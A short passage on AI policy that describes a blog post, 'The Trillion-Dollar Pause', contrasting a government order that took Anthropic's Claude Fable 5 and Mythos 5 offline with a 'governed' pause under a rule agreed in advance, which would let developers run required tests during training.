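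A developer can prepare its evidence only if it knows what officials will ask for. In June, Anthropic had to work that out after the government's order arrived. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a blog post written while Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still offline, contrasts that order with a "governed" pause. A governed pause would apply to the next model before its release and follow a rule the company had accepted in advance. Under such a rule, a company could run the required tests during training and plan its contracts around the likely delay.
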